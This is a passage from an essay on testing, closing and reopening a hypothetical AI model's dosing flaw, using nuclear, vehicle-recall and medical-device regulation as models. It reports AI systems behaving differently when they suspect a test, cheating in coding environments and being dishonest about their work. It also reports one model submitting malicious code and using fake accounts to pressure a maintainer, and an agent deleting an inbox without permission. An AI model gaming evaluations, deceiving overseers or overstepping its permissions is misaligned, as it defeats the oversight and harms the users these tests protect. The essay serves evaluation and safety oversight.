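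However, the combined result is only weak evidence about any single product. If the pharmacy chain's system prompt has brought the flaw back at its old rate, the chain's own 300 conversations have only a 14 percent chance of revealing it. Deployers with heavy medical use should still run at least 6,000 conversations through their finished products. The developer should also keep some test messages secret until the test, since a model can learn to handle published questions and still have the flaw.

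### Whether the repair lasts

A fix can pass a large test made of conversations like those the developer trained on, yet fail when users reword their questions or write in other languages, or when deployers fine-tune their copies of the model.

*When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the published experiment closest to Model M's case. Five language models were given requests that treated two names for the same drug as if they were different drugs. The models had the information needed to identify the mistake, but complied in up to 100 percent of cases. Fine-tuning models to reject such requests also improved their responses to kinds of illogical requests that were not in the training data, without lowering their general test scores. This is good evidence that a repair can generalize. It is weaker evidence about a rare flaw, because the original habit appeared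 in most answers, and a repair that removes most failures may still leave failures in 1 of every 2,000 answers.

Long conversations are a separate risk. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks in one message or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, mostly because the models became less reliable. The experiment did not involve a repaired flaw, but it is a good reason to test Model M in longer conversations as well as with single messages. Some test users should mention the wrong dose late in a conversation, and some should repeat it after the model has corrected them.

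Testers need to count conversations separately for each important language. If they divide 60,000 conversations equally among ten languages, they have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure in any given language where the flaw still occurs at its old rate. If they run 59,000 of the conversations in English, they could easily miss a flaw that remains in another language.

Later fine-tuning can change behavior that has no obvious connection to the new training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with security weaknesses. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. This is an extreme case, because most deployers would train on more innocent material. Still, a deployer cannot assume that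 the dosing repair has survived just because its own training data never mentioned drugs.

How the developer makes the repair may also affect how long it lasts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the data before training their models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, more than ten times as many as models repaired with existing methods after training. This result may not carry over to Model M, because removing knowledge is different from removing a habit of agreeing. The 300 deployers with private copies would still benefit from knowing which kind of repair they are getting.

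A repair can also damage other behavior. Suppose users state a *correct* dose to Model M in 400,000 conversations a day, and the repaired version wrongly disputes the dose in 1 of every 1,000. The repair would remove 20 failures a day and add 400, some of which might lead people to take the wrong amount. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in April 2026, when a line it had added to shorten Claude's messages also lowered Claude's performance. A closure test for Model M therefore needs a second set of conversations with correct doses, including unusual doses that a doctor might properly prescribe, and a limit on how many the model may dispute.

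### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave better because it recognizes the test. OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But o3's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

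Newer models very often suspect that they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends (UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)). Evaluators can therefore no longer treat suspicion as a rare complication that they can remove from the data. The figure does not mean that 96 percent of the results are wrong, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it.

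Anthropic has a measure that is closer to behavior. Its investigators examined the internal signals of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43 percent of transcripts, they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the behavior, or in which direction. Anyone deciding whether to close an issue would need that estimate.

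In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) placed models in a programming environment that tempted them to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but cut the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of the other environments built to tempt it, but did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

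An effect of that size would ruin the test for Model M. If the unrepaired model failed only a fifth as often when it recognized a test, its failure rate on recognized tests would be 1 in 10,000, and it would pass the 6,000-conversation test 55 percent of the time.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they compared handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real use at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose of the test moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved them substantially in the other. This may explain peralice's result too, because the added sentence also told the model that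 the test measured behavior. Model M's testers should avoid revealing that they are interested in wrong doses, for example by running 6,000 conversations in a row that each contain one.

Even two careful organizations can disagree about why a newer model does better. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. UK AISI and Anthropic both investigated and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they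 were being evaluated. The fix works if training is the reason, but there may be no fix if the models were responding to the evaluation.

Evaluators should not discount bad results as much as good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. The same gap between answers and actions matters for Model M, because a model that gives the right dose in a quiz may still agree with a confident user who states the wrong one.

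### What real use adds

Records of real conversations avoid part of this problem, since users supply the wording and the model is less likely to treat the conversation as a test. They also include the drugs, languages and long exchanges that test writers forget. The NRC's 2005 instruction to watch operating data had the same purpose.

Model M has 40,000 wrong-dose conversations a day. If reviewers could check one in ten of them, they would see 4,000 a day and reach 60,000 in 15 days. They would find about two failures a day at the old failure rate, or one every five days at a tenth of that rate.

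Field monitoring has serious limits. Software has to pick out the wrong-dose conversations, and it may miss the strangely worded ones where the flaw survives. Privacy rules may keep reviewers from reading conversations, especially medical ones. The developer cannot monitor private copies and may not be able to monitor those at cloud hosts. Reviewers also find each failure only after a user has received the bad answer, so monitoring should follow a successful test, not replace it.

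A useful intermediate step is to take old conversations, with permission and with names removed, cut them off just after the user states the wrong dose, and have the corrected model write the next reply. This tests the model on realistic conversations without any patient receiving its answers. It works less well for long exchanges, because the user's later messages were responses to the old model.

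### Closing the issue in parts

The NRC closed GSI-191 plant by plant. NRC's *Assessment of Debris Accumulation on PWR Sump Performance* lists separate completion dates, and partial closure letters for plants that had dealt with their strainers but not yet with debris that might reach the reactor core. This approach suits AI well because Model M's deployers would finish at very different times. The criteria below are only a proposal.

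| Party | Condition for closing its part |
|---|---|
| Developer | The corrected version passes a test that excludes 1 in 20,000, including long conversations and the main languages; it stays within the limit on disputing correct doses; 15 days of field review agree with the test |
| Cloud host | Every customer's requests go to the corrected version, with evidence of its identity, and the old version is no longer available |
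| Deployer whose users ask about medicines | It has confirmed the version and tested its finished product, and keeps the dose display until both are done |
| Other deployers | They have replied that their users cannot ask about medicines |
| Owner of a fine-tuned copy | The copy passes a 6,000-conversation test *after* its last fine-tuning |
| Issuer of the notice | Every known deployment has a recorded status, and someone independent has checked a sample |

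A deployer's reply should include its raw counts and a sample of transcripts. Many plants' written answers about their strainers gave NRC staff too little information to confirm that the test methods were acceptable, so the staff had to send many further questions.

Deployments whose deployers never reply should have their own status, such as "unconfirmed, presumed exposed", and the issuer should publish how many there are. With the delivery rates assumed for Model M's notice, 628 deployers would keep the flaw without having read about it. That total would fall by 144 if the developer withdrew the pinned version, and by another 280 if the hosts updated their services. The remaining 204 all have private copies. If medical use is spread evenly, about 14 of them have users who ask about medicines, but nobody would know which ones.

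The issue could then be closed for deployments on the developer's and the hosts' servers and remain open for private copies. This is untidy, and some deployments might stay on the list for years, but closing the whole issue could mean closing it while a pharmacy is still running the old weights.

A promise to retire a product should not close an issue either. In February 2017, after the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan said it would shut the plant down in October 2018, the NRC told the owner that the agency would take no further action on the strainer letter. By October 2017, the owner had postponed the shutdown to spring 2022.

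### When to reopen

The 1999 draft allowed anyone to resubmit a resolved issue if significant new information might affect its closure. That rule is sensible but vague, so a developer and its critics would probably disagree about which information was significant. The issuer could set the threshold for Model M in advance.

A single failure should not be enough to reopen the issue, because even at the repaired rate of 1 in 20,000, the model would agree with a wrong dose about twice a day. If reviewers check 28,000 wrong-dose conversations a week, they should expect 1.4 failures a week at the repaired rate and 14 at the old one. Reopening the issue after six or more failures in a week would cause a false alarm about once in six years. This rule would have a 99 percent chance of detecting a full return of the flaw within a week, and a 70 percent chance if the rate had climbed to only half the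 old one, or 1 in 4,000.

The issue should be reopened without any counting if someone finds a wording or language that reliably triggers the flaw, testers discover that the closure test was faulty, or a successor model fails the same test. Flaws can pass from one model to the next, as OpenAI's goblin habit did. The reopened issue should keep its number and gain a revision. The NRC instead gave the strainer problem a new number in 1996, so a reader who looks up only A-43 finds an issue marked as resolved.

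### Who could check

Only deployers can easily test their finished products, because they know the prompts and filters. But they also want the issue closed, and few have anyone trained to design a test. They should run the test messages they are given and report the counts, but not decide whether the repair itself works.

Independent evaluators are better suited to that decision. They can write test messages that the developer has never seen, pool results from many deployers, and compare them with field data. They need access to the corrected version and the developer's cooperation to get field data, so their agreement with the developer should let them publish a failed result. People who did not work on the original tests should review disputed cases. The NRC had three senior experts from outside the review team do this for the strainers, and by 2012 the process had helped settle the question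 for about two-thirds of the plants.

Where sector regulators have legal authority to inspect, they could check what deployers report. Pharmacy inspectors already visit pharmacies and could ask to see the dose display and send a few test messages. They would not need to visit every deployer. Suppose all 200 exposed deployers report that they have finished, but 20 have not. An inspector who visited 30 at random would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If that happened, the issuer would have to treat the 170 uninspected replies as unconfirmed.

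## What changes when one update reaches many deployments at once

Model M's developer can change the model behind 1,400 products in a night, while inspectors might need weeks to visit 30 pharmacies. Nuclear regulators have never had to plan for such rapid changes, because nobody can refit every reactor on the same day. A fast update can fix a flaw for many users within hours, but it can also introduce one. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a flaw through an update and removed it within a week.

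### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared just after the company withdrew the update, and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI's early assessment is that it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

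The new model flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's tests had not shown this. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favorable results over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

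| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Had restored it for free users and was still restoring it for paying ones |

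The last row comes from MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). OpenAI took about as long to remove the update as to release it. Users still had the flawed model for three to five days, mostly because the company didn't decide until Sunday that something was wrong. The rollback was also unusually simple because OpenAI developed, hosted and deployed ChatGPT, so nobody else had to act.

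Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The criticism is fair, since OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no release test for it. Afterward, the company said it would add such a test and let bad behavior block a release even when other measurements looked good. It also promised to let some users try certain updates early and to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

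### Three cases from 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to release the model in October. The model was less lazy, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other problems, as a reason to block a release, so this decision is some evidence that the promise had an effect, but it is little evidence about flaws that OpenAI's tests still miss.

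Another of OpenAI's promises from 2025, to let users choose among several default personalities, turned out less well. One personality it later offered, Nerdy, was the source of the goblin habit. OpenAI does not connect the promise to the habit, but they suggest that a remedy for one flaw can lead to another.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to discourage GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins. It then published a command that lets users delete the instruction from their own machines. Letting users delete an instruction about goblins is harmless, but a dosing safeguard that users could delete would be a poor interim measure.

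Anthropic's three faulty changes to Claude Code and related products lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. They affected different groups of users on different schedules, so the overall effect looked to Anthropic like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic can release a new version of Claude Code quickly, and most of the delay, as with GPT-4o, came before anyone knew what to reverse. Anthropic now plans a trial period and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable.

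### What an overnight update leaves behind

Suppose Model M's corrected version passes its tests, and the developer moves the floating alias to it. That repairs 1,400 of the 3,000 deployments. If use is spread evenly across deployments, 53 percent of the expected harm continues until somebody else acts. If the flaw caused one injury a day before the update, about 0.2 injuries a day would continue on the pinned version, 0.23 at cloud hosts and 0.1 on private copies.

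Deployers are unlikely to use the model equally, however. The pharmacy chain runs the pinned version and has 10 percent of all the wrong-dose conversations. If the other deployers share the rest equally, 58 percent of the harm continues after the update. The chain accounts for as much harm as 333 average deployers, so the developer should call the chain before sending reminders to hundreds of small accounts.

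The developer can eventually force everyone off the pinned version by withdrawing it. Companies normally give long notice because deployers need time to test a replacement. OpenAI's deprecation policy promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Companies that host models set their own terms. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most models launched on Amazon Bedrock since September 7, 2026, and 45 days for the others launched since then. In 2025, Microsoft promised at least 60 days for generally available OpenAI models, though its terms may have changed since. The *Model Support Policy* of DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, provides for a first notice 14 days before a model is retired.

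The table applies each period to Model M's pinned version, assuming that all 600 deployers wait until the last day.

| Notice period | Companies that use it | Expected injuries while deployers wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | OpenAI and Amazon, for most models | 37 |
| 60 days | Anthropic; Microsoft in 2025 | 12 |
| 45 days | Amazon, for some models | 9 |
| 14 days | DigitalOcean | 3 |

These are the usual notice periods, and OpenAI's policy allows a faster withdrawal if safety requires it. Notice can also be shorter in practice. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave customers three months to stop using the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which looks inconsistent with the six months it promised.

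Withdrawing a version overnight would also cause harm. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so an unprepared deployer of Model M would avoid the model's few failures but also lose its many corrections.

The developer could instead redirect the pinned name to the corrected version. This would keep products running but break the promise that made deployers choose a pinned version. Microsoft says the weights of a generally available model on Azure, its cloud service, are fixed, so a repair has to arrive as a new version. Deployers choose in advance whether their product upgrades automatically whenever a new default version appears, only when the current version retires, or never. If they choose the last setting and do nothing, their product stops working when the version retires.

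Guidance on Microsoft's community site recommends automatic upgrades for low-risk products and manual, certified upgrades for high-risk ones. This is sensible for routine updates but produces the wrong order in an emergency, because the tutoring service would get the dosing repair immediately and the pharmacy chain would get it last. Deployers could avoid this by choosing a separate setting for urgent safety repairs that lets the developer move them to the repaired version at once but requires it to keep the old version available for comparison. No major provider is known to offer such a setting.

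Cloud hosts can add further delays. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement dates, and Anthropic tells customers on any cloud platform to check those dates instead of relying on an email. Models launched on Bedrock before September 2026 stay there for at least 12 months, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. In Azure's service for US government customers, Microsoft upgrades one region at a time. It does not automatically upgrade customers with reserved computing capacity, who may well be its heaviest users.

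Deployers that have fine-tuned a model on the developer's servers may be unable to fine-tune a corrected version. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and from January 6, 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. A customer notified of a shared flaw after that date would have to rely on prompts and filters or move to another model.

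Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of a model. Commenting on the GPT-4o rollback, Roetzer told readers of the Marketing AI Institute that an open-source model could not be rolled back in the same way. The developer can replace the file on its website with a corrected one, and a license might let it forbid further use of the old one, but existing copies will still run. Model M's private copies would cause about 37 injuries a year if no owner replaced them. Running a private copy also protects a deployer from faulty updates, because a change like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o would never reach it.

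### What people lose when updates are fast

Nuclear plants usually make major changes at different times, often while they are already shut down for refueling, so the owners of later plants can learn from the first ones. Owners in other countries, for example, learned from the clogged strainers at Barsebäck before their own plants had such an accident. When 1,400 products all change at 06:00, none of their owners can learn from another's experience first.

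Each deployer also loses the chance to test the new version in its own product first. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both the old and new models and compare the answers before switching. A deployer on a floating alias can do this only if the developer offers the new version separately beforehand.

Such tests are worthwhile because a model that improves overall may get worse at something a particular deployer needs. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Its accuracy fell from 84 percent in March 2023 to 51 percent in June, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. The Claude Code prompt change of April 2026 had passed weeks of internal testing before Anthropic found that it lowered performance. OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Astra less lazy, but the model overstepped its instructions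 more. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and getting it to persist through obstacles.

All of these declines were large enough to show up in ordinary tests or in use. But a flaw that appears in 1 of every 2,000 relevant conversations would barely change an average score, so a deployer could compare two versions carefully and still miss it.

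Investigators also need the old version. If a patient took the wrong dose last month, someone may want to reproduce the conversation with the model the patient used. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, which helps protect the main piece of evidence. But outsiders generally cannot use a retired model, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies. The weights also may not be enough, because the Claude faults in 2025 and 2026 came from other software or from prompts. The developer would need to keep those too.

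Outsiders have less control over tests than they once did, even for current models. Anthropic's October 2026 interface no longer accepts the settings that control how random a model's answers are, so a tester can't reduce the randomness to make an answer easier to reproduce.

Fast updates leave little time for outside review. Few outsiders could have checked the GPT-4o update before its release, because OpenAI had not announced it. Fortune reported that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its hidden system prompt, and compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback. Reviewers should not have to depend on such tricks. Even when the developer cannot wait for their conclusions, it could give them the old and new prompts and temporary access to both versions.

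### A faulty update that spread in minutes

A faulty update sent to many computers at once can cause widespread damage before its developer withdraws it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file caused Falcon to read memory that it should not have, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines and hospitals were among those affected.

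Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but came too late for many others. A computer that crashes whenever it starts may be unable to download a repair, so technicians had to delete the file by hand, machine by machine. Some customers had stayed on older versions of Falcon for stability. This didn't protect them, because that choice applied only to the main program, and CrowdStrike sent its configuration files to everyone. The company has since released such files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

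A model on the developer's servers is usually easier to restore, because the developer can switch the alias back to the previous model without touching the deployer's machines. However, a rollback cannot undo what the model has already done. Pearl mentions an AI agent that deleted a Meta researcher's entire inbox without permission. Restoring the previous model would not bring back messages deleted this way.

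Customers who pin an AI model to one version could be in a similar position to those who had stayed on older versions of Falcon. Model M's developer could put a filter in front of all the models on its servers, including the pinned version, which would change how the product behaves without changing the pinned weights. That may be the fastest way to protect the pharmacy chain's customers, but a badly designed filter could break all 2,000 products on those servers, including those whose owners thought they had opted out of sudden changes.

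### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in how quickly they work, how many deployments they reach and how easy they are to reverse. The times below are rough estimates, except for the rollback time, which is OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o.

| Remedy | Time to apply | Reach for Model M | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Hours to days | 2,000 on the developer's servers; 700 more if hosts add it | Easy |
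| System prompt | Hours | Each deployer has to change its own | Easy |
| Routing to another model | Hours to days | Same as a filter | Easy |
| Rollback | About 24 hours | The 1,400 on the floating alias | Easy while both versions exist |
| Retraining | Days to months | The 1,400 at once; others after they or their hosts act | Easy only if the developer keeps the old version |

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt as an interim measure and then rolled the model back. Both steps would be harder for Model M's developer. It doesn't control its deployers' prompts, so 3,000 organizations would have to add an instruction about doses. Some would forget, and others might find that the instruction interfered with the rest of their prompt, as Anthropic's length limit did.

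A rollback only helps if an earlier version lacks the flaw and is still available. For the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI could restore a version from the week before. Model M's pinned version has the same dosing flaw as the floating alias, so moving users to it would not fix the problem. The goblin habit had persisted through several generations of models, so restoring the previous generation would not have removed it.

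Routing is more promising for a narrow flaw. The developer could send questions about medicines to another model that handles them better and leave all other conversations alone. But the software that picks out those questions would miss some, and the second model might have flaws that nobody has tested for.

For Model M, the developer could reasonably start by asking exposed deployers to display official doses, then add a filter on its own servers within a day or two, and release the retrained version once it has passed its tests. Under the NRC's rules, inspectors would normally see a change at one plant after another. A mistake in the filter would affect thousands of products at once, so the developer should monitor the filter from the first hour.

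### Releasing a correction in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users, checks for problems, and then increases the share. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra this way in September 2026, starting with businesses so that they could address security weaknesses before the model reached more people, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But when an update repairs a safety flaw, a staged release leaves users with the flaw until the update reaches them.

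Suppose Model M's corrected version disputes 1 in every 1,000 correct doses, a side effect the closure tests missed. Users on the floating alias state about 187,000 correct doses a day if use is evenly spread. Reviewers check one in ten. The next table shows a four-day release and includes injuries from the old flaw only on the floating alias.

| Day | Share on the new version | Correct doses wrongly disputed | Wrong disputes that reviewers see | Injuries from the old flaw |
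|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 10% | 19 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 50% | 93 | 9 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 100% | 187 | 19 | 0 |

If the reviewers stop the release at the end of any day on which they find a wrong dispute, they have an 87 percent chance of stopping it by the end of the second day. On average, the staged release would produce about 29 wrong disputes, compared with 187 if the correction were released to everyone at once and reversed after a day. If 5 percent of wrong disputes injure someone, the staged release would lead to about 1.5 injuries, compared with 9.3 for the release to everyone at once.

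When the correction has no side effect, releasing it in stages only delays it, which leads to about 1.1 more injuries. When it has this side effect, staging prevents about 7.5 injuries, after allowing for the extra injuries from the old flaw. Staging is therefore better if the chance of such a side effect is above about 13 percent. If the old flaw were ten times as harmful, that threshold would rise to 74 percent, and the developer should probably release the correction immediately. If an interim measure halved the harm from the old flaw during the release, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent.

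Stages can also give false reassurance. Reviewers have only about a one-in-six chance of seeing the side effect on the first day, so an uneventful day at 1 percent is weak evidence that the side effect is absent. It would be better to include some pharmacy conversations in the early stages and have a pharmacist review the answers before patients receive them, because starting only with low-risk products such as the tutoring service would not test the dosing repair.

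What reviewers measure is at least as important. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group before releasing it, and went ahead partly because the group liked it. A longer trial that measured approval would probably have made the update look even better, because users were rewarding the behavior that turned out to be the flaw.

### Two rules for products that change after sale

US regulators oversee other products that companies can alter after selling them. An American carmaker that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. It must also notify the owners and provide a free remedy. These duties still apply when the carmaker can repair every car with a software update sent over the internet.

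In September 2021, Tesla sent its cars an update that helped Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, recognize the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. Tesla did not file a recall, and the next month NHTSA asked it to explain why. Later that month, a new test version of Tesla's driving software caused false collision warnings and sometimes unnecessary braking. Tesla corrected it within days and then filed a recall for nearly 12,000 vehicles, although almost all of them already had the repair. The recall left a public record of a defect that might otherwise have been fixed without one.

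NHTSA also checks whether a software repair works. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles for a software update to improve how Autopilot keeps drivers attentive. In April 2024, after cars with the update had crashed, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. It noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Under a similar rule, Model M's developer would have to report the dosing flaw within five working days of deciding that it was a safety defect, even if it had already moved the alias. It would have to notify deployers on every route, supply the corrected weights free and report how many deployers had installed them. The rule would make silent repairs illegal, but it would still depend partly on the developer to decide that it had a defect. The developer would also have a harder time than carmakers finding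 the people affected, because states register vehicles and their owners.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize changes to an AI-enabled medical device before they are made. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave the agency this authority in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

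A plan for Model M might allow the developer to retrain it to correct wrong doses more often. The plan would specify the closure tests, limit how often the new version could dispute correct doses, and require the developer to restore the old version if the new one exceeded that limit. The developer could release a repair within hours of it passing the tests, because the outside review would already have taken place.

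The FDA approach suits medical devices better than general-purpose models. A device has a stated medical use, which lets the company and the agency decide what to test. Model M has thousands of uses, and its developer doesn't know most of them. A plan can also omit the behavior that later causes trouble. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a plan based on its tests at the time would probably have allowed the GPT-4o update.

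A deployer could write a narrower plan for its own product. If the pharmacy chain's assistant counted as a medical device, the company responsible for it would have to keep model changes within the authorized plan. The company could hardly promise this while using a floating alias, which the developer can point to a different version without asking. It would need a contract requiring the developer to describe each new version in advance and support the old one while the company tests the replacement, with a faster procedure for urgent repairs.
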